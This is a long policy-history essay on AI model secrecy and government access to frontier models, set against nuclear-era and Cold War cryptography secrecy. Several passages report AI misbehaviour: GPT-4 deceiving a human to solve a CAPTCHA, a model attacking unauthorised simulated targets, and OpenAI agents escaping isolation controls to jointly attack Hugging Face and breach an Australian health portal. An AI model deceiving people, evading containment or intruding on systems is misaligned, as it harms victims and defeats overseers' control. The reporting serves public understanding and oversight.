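Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, routinely tests leading models before release, with the companies' voluntary cooperation. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

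The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. "This has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out," the official said.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a group of American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the request to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6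 Luna, all launched on 22 September. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is less clear whether it complied.

AISI kept some of its access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute still tested some of the world's most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI later published its results for Astra. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model attacked simulated targets it had no permission to touch in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported on 28 September.

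The Astra test seems inconsistent with a policy that covers every new model, unless American officials had already finished reviewing Astra or the policy was newer than the official implied. The White House asked for a delay rather than a ban, but a delay can have the same effect if a company releases its model as soon as the American review ends. AISI could then test the model like any other customer, but too late to prompt repairs before the launch.

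The official's reason makes sense for a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, because every extra user makes it more likely that someone will exploit a flaw before the software's owner fixes it. It is a less convincing reason to exclude Britain, which already shares some of America's most sensitive intelligence. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so they need the warning too.

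*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to models before release. It listed the lack of a legal power to demand access among ten gaps in British policy. Such a power would help if a company were reluctant to give access, but if the American government objected, the company might have to disobey one country or the other.

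Canada, France and four other countries signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings of danger. Neither the United States nor China has signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. A lab that promised a timely test would also have trouble delivering it if the US government asked for a delay.

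### What companies already withheld

AI companies were keeping secrets long before the June order. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, how its training data was assembled, and the training method. No government had ordered OpenAI to withhold these details; the company cited competition and the safety implications of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

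The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led scorecard, gives a rough idea of the trend. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each kind of information it discloses, such as the sources of its training data, how much computing power it used and how people use the finished model.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
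| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The index fell after 2024, but the later scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the researchers changed some of the questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Part of the earlier rise came from companies giving the researchers previously unpublished information. The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the information is true.

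Still, the decline came before the June order, so the order cannot have caused it. The highest and lowest scores in the 2025 ranking also don't suggest that defence work was the main cause. IBM, a long-standing government contractor, scored 95. Midjourney, which makes an image generator of little military interest, and xAI, a Pentagon supplier, tied for last place with 14. Three companies are too few to be conclusive, but commercial secrecy explains Midjourney's score much better than national security does.

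Safety claims were also hard to check before the order. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that outsiders lacked reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims were accurate.

Commercial and security motives for secrecy can reinforce each other. A company that wants to hide its methods from competitors has a more respectable excuse if it can say it is hiding them from China. Only internal documents would show how often this happens, since the methods stay hidden from the public either way. The government's role is easier to identify, because commercial motives don't explain why officials classified their threshold, withheld the framework, and asked companies to make an ally wait.

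### What still gets out

Companies have continued to publish a good deal about their models' dangers while saying less about how they build them. The GPT-4 report came with a long system card, a document describing a model's risks and test results. It disclosed that GPT-4, during a test, persuaded a human worker to solve a website's anti-robot puzzle by pretending to have a vision impairment. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

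The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also produced an unusually full public record. In August OpenAI published an account, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published independent ones. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of the company's research systems. These embarrassing facts came out despite OpenAI's defence contracts and the classified benchmark.

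But this incident had a victim outside the company, Hugging Face, which announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government health data portal in June, and the public learned of it in September from Australian officials, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. If a model misbehaves entirely inside a lab, nobody outside can report it. A September letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups blamed companies, not the government, for a lack of full transparency about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

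California and the European Union now require AI developers to disclose some information. The California law that protects whistleblowers at AI labs also makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or national security, but must generally explain the redactions. In November a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom proposed cutting the reporting deadline to 48 hours and making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must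 also report serious incidents to EU regulators.

These laws give governments more information than they give the public. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, although the state must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. European regulators can demand technical documents that citizens can't see. A foreign government without such a law may have to rely on what AI companies publish or what its own agencies discover.

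### Using national security to demand publication

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a proposal that names no author or sponsor, uses the language of weapons programmes to call for more openness. It recommends that the United States treat AI as it treats nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and weapons, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous models.

Federal standards experts, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government would publish them within six months. They would be based on the Energy Department's categories of nuclear hazard and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The biosafety levels are public, and knowing them doesn't help anyone steal a virus.

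The proposal would also place federal examiners inside the leading labs, with full access to facilities and models. They would check the labs' protections against theft and misuse but would have no say over content moderation or business decisions. Unlike the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in, the examiners would not depend on a company for access. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil penalties.

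National security framing doesn't have to lead to secret standards, since the proposal calls for a public rulebook. But the proposal doesn't require examiners to publish what they find, and defence contractors would disclose known risks and serious incidents to the government rather than the public.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler also want compulsory checks, but would give the central role to the NSA, an intelligence agency. Their bill, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models and information about training and safety tests before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30, and companies would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the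 model.

Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. He is right about tests that draw on secret intelligence, such as what a hostile state already knows about making a pathogen. But outside testers need clearances partly because the government has classified the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". If hazard levels were published, a company, a legislator or an ally could at least ask which level the NSA had assigned to a model and whether the model's safeguards matched that level.

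## Could openness have prevented the nuclear arms race?

People on both sides of the argument over AI labs cite the atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. Critics of secrecy point out that both governments refused and an arms race followed. Defenders of strong security reply that physicists kept a vital measurement from Nazi Germany, and that Soviet spies in the American programme helped Stalin catch up. Historians have found problems with both accounts.

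### Physicists try to keep a secret

German chemists found in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might follow. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, to consider withholding his results. Many physicists disliked the idea. Situational Awareness quotes Edward Teller's recollection that Niels Bohr insisted nobody would ever succeed in producing nuclear energy and that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics".

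Joliot turned Szilard down that April, replying that the proposal was reasonable but came too late because the American press already knew of similar work. His team then published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons, and within days German physicists were alerting their government. Joliot's refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's plan, which needed every capable laboratory to join.

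By 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists had agreed to let a committee hold back sensitive papers. But the missing papers were themselves a clue to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

The best-known success of this self-censorship concerns graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite would probably work, and Szilard persuaded him, despite his reluctance, not to publish. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite's absorption incorrectly and concluded that the material was useless. Situational Awareness says that the Germans, without Fermi's figures to correct them, turned to heavy water, and that this mistake doomed their programme.

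The historian Mark Walker disputes this. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out in 1941 that impurities such as boron could explain a result like Bothe's, and he told the army. The army decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much when Germany already controlled a heavy water plant in Norway. Early in 1942 it also concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war. Fermi's silence denied the Germans a useful check on Bothe's result, but they had a correct explanation anyway. According to Hatz, Katja Grace's study of Szilard credits him with limited or ambiguous success, although his campaign probably helped create the stricter censorship that followed.

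### Bohr's case for telling Moscow

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied project. In a 1964 lecture published in Meade's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, recalled that Bohr's first serious question there was whether the bomb was really big enough. Oppenheimer also said Bohr was confident that the alliance with Moscow would not outlast the war unless something changed. Bohr also expected bombs to become much easier to make.

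In his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) quoted his July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt, in which he warned that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace" to everyone's security. He argued that countries would have to be open about their industries and military preparations to prevent a secret competition, but that none would agree to this without a guarantee of common security. He thought governments could judge each other's sincerity only by discussing what each was prepared to concede.

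As a modest first step, Bohr proposed that the allies ask one another what they would do if the physics, which everyone already knew in outline, led to an atomic bomb. Nobody would hand over a design. He thought they had to ask while the Soviet Union was still an ally and the bomb did not yet exist. In 1945 he warned that the same approach, if made later, would look like an attempt at coercion.

Churchill angrily rejected Bohr's idea, according to CERN Courier. Roosevelt was friendlier, and Bohr left their meeting believing he had made an impression. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say that Bohr had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether he was a security risk. In September 1944, in the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a suggestion that "the world should be informed", which went well beyond Bohr's proposal. They also ordered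 enquiries to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saw little danger that Bohr would leak anything, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

Soviet intelligence approached Bohr in November 1945, and a former KGB officer later claimed that Bohr had passed on secrets. But according to the original report to Stalin, which the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) examined, Bohr's answers went little beyond what the Americans had already published.

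Stalin had known of the British bomb project since September 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Official silence therefore couldn't hide the existence of Allied bomb research from him, but it did show him that his allies were trying to hide it. The US Congress, by contrast, learned only in 1947 that Roosevelt had signed a secret atomic agreement with Churchill at Quebec in 1943.

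Bush and his colleague James Conant shared Bohr's concern. Twelve days after the Hyde Park meeting, they warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that excessive secrecy might start an arms race. They proposed publishing the science and keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, much as people now propose guarding an AI model's weights but publishing safety findings.

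### What Hiroshima gave away

In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago under James Franck urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control nuclear weapons, and that the United States couldn't stay ahead for long by keeping secrets or cornering the world's uranium. It suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, replied that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. At Potsdam in July, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

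The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August revealed the most useful fact, that a bomb worked. Six days later the government published an official account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves, who had guarded the project's secrets most strictly, supported publication because he wanted to justify the expense and put up what he called a "security fence" between what people could discuss and what they couldn't. In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein therefore treats the Smyth Report as an instrument of secrecy as well as a disclosure.

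The Smyth Report revealed more than Groves intended. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves deleted from the second edition a reference to the unforeseen "poisoning" of the reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the deletion, which alerted them to a problem their own reactors might have. Szilard, once the leading advocate of secrecy, was by now fighting the army's control of atomic energy, and he attacked the report for giving too much away.

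Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, came round to something like Bohr's view. In April he had told Truman, in his *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945), that the American lead couldn't last indefinitely. For a time he hoped to use the bomb to extract concessions from Moscow, but on 11 September he changed his mind. He proposed that the United States approach the Soviet Union directly and offer to stop work on bombs and set aside those it had if the Russians and British agreed to do the same. He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if Americans negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". Truman's cabinet discussed the proposal ten days later and was divided over it.

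On 5 September 1945, Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers showing that the Soviet Union was running atomic spies. One of them was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given his contacts samples of uranium. Canada's prime minister told Truman within weeks, but the public heard nothing until February 1946, when the story broke and support for international control dropped sharply. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Groves helped to stir up alarm, and that even scientists became less willing to back an agreement once they heard that Congress might investigate them.

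### An authority that would own the danger

A month after the spy scare, the State Department received the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the most detailed plan yet for controlling the bomb. The report is named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, but Oppenheimer shaped much of it.

The planners thought that inspection alone would fail. If a country could lawfully run a uranium plant to generate power, inspectors would have to decide whether its managers secretly intended to make a bomb. The planners' solution was to stop countries from running such plants at all:

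1. The United Nations would create an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and do all the mining and refining.
2. The authority alone would carry out dangerous activities, meaning those that could lead to a bomb. Anyone who found a country running its own uranium mine or enrichment plant would have found a violation, whatever the country said the plant was for.
3. Countries could still do research and run power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it unsuitable for bombs.
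4. The authority would do its own weapons research. Without it, as the Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, its staff wouldn't know enough to recognise new threats.
5. It would spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized those on its soil, the others would have plants of their own and perhaps a year's warning before the first bomb.
6. The United States would hand over its knowledge, then its plants and finally its bombs.

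The third step rested on the planners' mistaken hope that mixing another form of uranium or plutonium into the fuel would make it unusable in weapons. They admitted that a determined country might undo the mixing, and other scientists soon criticised them for relying on it. The plan also did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier Congress trusted, to present an American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote it. He presented his version on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later.

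| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | International authority owns them | Private industry runs them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
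| Violations | A warning that lets other countries respond | Swift punishment that no country can veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law; the Security Council veto remains |

The argument over the veto probably mattered least, although it attracted the most attention. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the choice would be whether to go to war, and no voting rule could settle that. The order of the steps was a greater obstacle. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

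Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault. The United States would destroy its bombs before governments discussed how to check that nobody was building new ones. Historians think Moscow proposed the plan mainly for propaganda. Two and a half weeks after Baruch's speech, the Americans began a series of atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific.

The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, describes a letter from the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warning Soviet leaders that they looked weak because they seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway does not take this as proof that Stalin wanted an agreement, because a reasonable-sounding alternative also helped Stalin deny the Americans any political benefit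 from their monopoly. On 30 December the commission endorsed Baruch's report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept it from going further.

### A secrecy law that shut out an ally

While the talks went on, Congress was writing a law to govern atomic energy at home. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information, which senators rewrote as a section on "control" after the spy scare. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, treated nearly all knowledge about bombs and nuclear fuel as secret unless officials released it, and barred them from sharing it with other governments.

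The act broke a promise that few Americans knew about. Roosevelt had agreed at Hyde Park to "full collaboration" with Britain after the war. According to the State Department's notes to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement after Roosevelt died, and Stimson had to ask the British for theirs. McMahon later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed the act in that form if it had known about the wartime promises.

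In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The American act gave Britain a strong reason to duplicate a programme it had helped to create, though not the only one. Britain had already restarted its own atomic work, and the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, wanted a British bomb partly so that Americans would stop talking down to him. The legislators who passed the act did not know about the Hyde Park promise they were breaking, so secrecy in Washington helped spread nuclear weapons to another country.

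### Would Stalin have held back?

Baruch's terms can't have started the Soviet programme, because Stalin ordered a crash effort on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch presented them. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. They draw on Holloway and on Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). Stalin didn't seem to fear an arms race, opposed letting foreign inspectors in, and regarded scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

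Bohr's defenders can fairly reply that this evidence mostly dates from after Hiroshima. Bohr had predicted that an offer made after the Americans had the bomb would look like coercion, so Stalin's refusal in 1946 does not show how he would have answered in 1944. But Stalin had been funding a small bomb project since 1943 and already knew from his spies what Bohr wanted Roosevelt to tell him. An official message might have reduced his suspicions by telling him something about American intentions, but it is hard to see why it would have persuaded him to do without the weapon.

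Full openness might even have been dangerous. In the late 1940s several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States held back partly because it knew little about the Soviet programme or where to strike. Inspectors would have provided that information. Openness would also have revealed how few bombs the United States had. In January 1946 American planners assumed they would need 196 for a war with the Soviet Union, but at the end of that year they had about seven.

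### How secrecy misled Washington

Groves told policymakers that the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to build a bomb. It took four, as Bush and Conant had warned it might. Groves based his estimate on a secret Anglo-American effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 controlled 97 percent of output. He would not discuss the effort, so few people could challenge his estimate, and he dismissed critics by saying they lacked his information. Truman believed him, but the Soviet Union found uranium in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe it occupied.

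A president who expected a Soviet bomb in four years would have had a stronger reason to bargain in 1946. He might also have had a stronger reason to attack, so better information would not necessarily have led to peace. Still, the best-documented harm of secrecy in these years is that it kept a bad estimate from the people most able to correct it, and that estimate made an arms race look easy for the United States to win. An AI lab or agency that kept its estimate of its rivals' progress secret could make the same mistake.

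### What the spies saved

The most valuable Soviet spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission and described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets in detail. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

In 1951 the congressional committee on atomic energy estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, which implies a saving of two or three years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design in September 1951, which is roughly consistent with both figures. But nobody can know how long the programme would have taken without espionage. A shortage of uranium, which stolen drawings couldn't fix, delayed the programme as much as a lack of ideas did. Lavrenti Beria, the secret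 police chief who ran the programme, also distrusted the stolen material and used it largely to check his own scientists' work, so it saved less time than it could have.

Better security would therefore have delayed the arms race but not prevented it. A two-year delay could still have mattered, because without the spies the Soviet Union might have had no bomb when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Nobody knows whether Stalin would then have refused to approve the invasion.

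Weak security also damaged the chances of an agreement. Craig and Radchenko argue that the discovery of the spying did much to turn Washington away from international control, while the historian Gregg Herken thinks it mattered less. If Craig and Radchenko are right, the case supports the defenders' claim that theft damages diplomacy. But the theft had this effect partly because American officials and the public believed so firmly in a single "atomic secret". Scientists kept explaining, with little effect, that much of the basic physics was public and that the hard part was industrial.

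Neither openness nor tighter security would have removed the larger causes of the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and only the United States had the bomb, so almost any sequence of steps toward international control would have left one of them exposed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that even well-informed and well-organised negotiators would probably have failed.

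### Where AI differs

According to Hatz, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks Los Alamos shows that the key ideas behind a powerful AI system would leak even from a project guarded that well. He therefore expects that rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety work at the end. This counts against Leopold Aschenbrenner's hope that security can preserve a lead of a year or two. Ord's argument applies less to model weights, which are easier to guard than ideas. But a stolen copy of the weights could save a thief far more time than Fuchs saved Stalin, who still needed uranium and reactors.

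An AI agreement might also be harder to police. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report could treat any national uranium mine as a warning sign because a country had few innocent reasons to keep one. Data centres have many ordinary uses, so it is much less clear which ones an international authority would have to own.

The politics may be more favourable now, though. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests are less completely opposed. Hatz reports Benjamin Boudreaux's argument that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained by keeping other countries from getting the bomb. On that view, the United States and China are more likely to agree on limits once both feel endangered by AI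 than while either expects to win the race.

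## How Cold War governments divided open science from secret work

After Congress made nearly all knowledge about the atomic bomb secret in 1946, officials and scientists spent four decades arguing about how to treat other fields. In 1985 President Reagan adopted a rule that left most university research open. It is good evidence that a government can keep some knowledge secret without closing a whole field, but he wrote it for universities rather than companies.

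### Secret from birth

Congress's 1954 revision of the Atomic Energy Act uses the term "Restricted Data" for secret information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy.

Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data need not come from the government. In *'Born Classified'*, the press lawyer James Goodale (1979) explained that, under the government's reading of the act, the government didn't have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. A private citizen who worked out a bomb design at home could therefore create a secret he was forbidden to share. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

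The doctrine came to court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, by his account using only unclassified sources. *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine, sent his article to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret parts, but the magazine refused and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred *The Progressive* from publishing the technical passages of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build the bomb in a basement and that some of the information was already public, but he thought the article brought together concepts that were not public and could help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, but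 wrongly ruling against the government might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

An injunction could stop one magazine that had asked officials to check its facts, but not everyone else able to work out the same information. Other publications then printed it. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the government dropped its case and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No appeals court ever ruled on the doctrine.

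The born-secret rule could still affect AI companies. The Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for how someone arrives at a nuclear weapon design, so if an AI model produced one from public papers, its developer might be holding Restricted Data.

### The fight over cryptography

Cryptography, the science of codes, had no equivalent law, although the NSA had long dominated the field. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography", which introduced public-key encryption. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second, private key that unlocks it. Strangers can therefore communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency regarded the technique as classified, even though it acknowledged that the two men had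 used no classified material.

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing cryptography research might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. Its new director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied trying to suppress research. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

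Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff wouldn't tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman could legally publish, but warned that if a court disagreed, Hellman himself would have to serve any jail sentence. The lawyer also advised against letting his two student co-authors speak, so they stood beside Hellman on stage while he presented the disputed work at a conference in October. The government took no action.

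The government briefly had more success with patents. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, not to disclose an encryption device he had invented. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. The office didn't explain the order, say how long it would last or tell him how to appeal. Three Seattle engineers received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders later that year.

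Inman also sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography, but the NSA history calls his bill "dead on arrival". The NSA had been reviewing grant proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major government funder of research, but had missed the importance of one from Ronald Rivest of MIT. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, a public-key system that later protected most encrypted internet traffic. In 1980 Inman warned the NSF that publishing the results of new proposals by Rivest and Leonard Adleman could seriously harm national security. The NSF funded both proposals anyway but required the researchers to report results that might need classification.

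In 1981, a group of nine people, including academics and the NSA's general counsel, proposed a compromise in which researchers could voluntarily send the NSA their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The group had rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not clearly assess the need for secrecy. The NSA would explain any objections as far as it could, and an author could take a dispute to a five-member committee, two of whose members the NSA chose. Even then, the author could still publish. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. By 1982, the scheme had handled about 46 papers. The NSA raised concerns about two of them and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

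Inman recalled that the scheme lasted about a decade before it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Private companies needed encryption that the government wasn't going to provide, and the First Amendment made it hard to stop researchers from speaking. The basic ideas had also spread too widely to suppress. As early as 1977, RSA's inventors had received 7,000 requests for their technical report.

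Open research did not require the government to give up all its advantages, because the NSA could still influence research funding and national standards. The agency asked IBM to cut the key in a widely used encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. That made trying every possible key 256 times faster than at 64 bits.

According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Inman later concluded that the damage was smaller than he had feared, because foreign users adopted strong encryption slowly. By 2014 he was as worried about protecting private computer systems as Hellman had been in the 1970s, and he cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter. If the NSA had suppressed the field, it might have preserved some of its ability to spy abroad but left American companies easier to steal from. Hellman also had regrets, and came to think he had acted partly out of ego, without trying hard enough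 to understand the government's position.

### How much leaked through open science?

American officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American research to strengthen its military. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a study by a National Academies panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, much of it useful to its military, but very little of it through universities and open science.

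The more important routes were legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade and resale through other countries. Among losses that had been critical to national security, the panel found no documented example that came directly from open scientific communication.

The panel admitted that this did not prove such losses had never occurred. It also thought open research was less useful to the Soviet military because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and secrecy kept scientists' findings from them. That reasoning doesn't apply well to Chinese AI companies, where the people who read a paper may also build the product.

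The panel was more concerned about "know-how", the practical steps that turn a scientific principle into something people can manufacture. Visitors usually learn it by working in a laboratory for months, because it is hard to convey in writing or a short conversation. An AI company's training methods are similar, since much of what makes them work is unwritten knowledge held by its staff.

The National Academies panel concluded that most university research should be unrestricted and that a little of it should be classified. Between the two it allowed a narrow "gray area". The government could restrict research there only if the technology met all four of these tests:

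1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

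Even then, the government could only bar citizens of certain countries from a project it funded and ask for 60 days to suggest changes to a paper. The university would keep the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to record every such restriction, and opposed using export controls in these cases.

The report contrasted "security by secrecy" with "security by accomplishment", in which a country protects itself by making discoveries faster than its rivals. Its best example was the transistor. Americans freely shared what they knew about it in the early 1950s, which helped the United States take a commanding lead in electronics and computing. This strategy works if the country that publishes can exploit the results faster than its rivals. That was a fairly safe assumption when the rival was the Soviet Union, but it is riskier for AI because Chinese companies are close behind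 American ones.

### Reagan's rule

In September 1985 Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive says that the products of "fundamental research" should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

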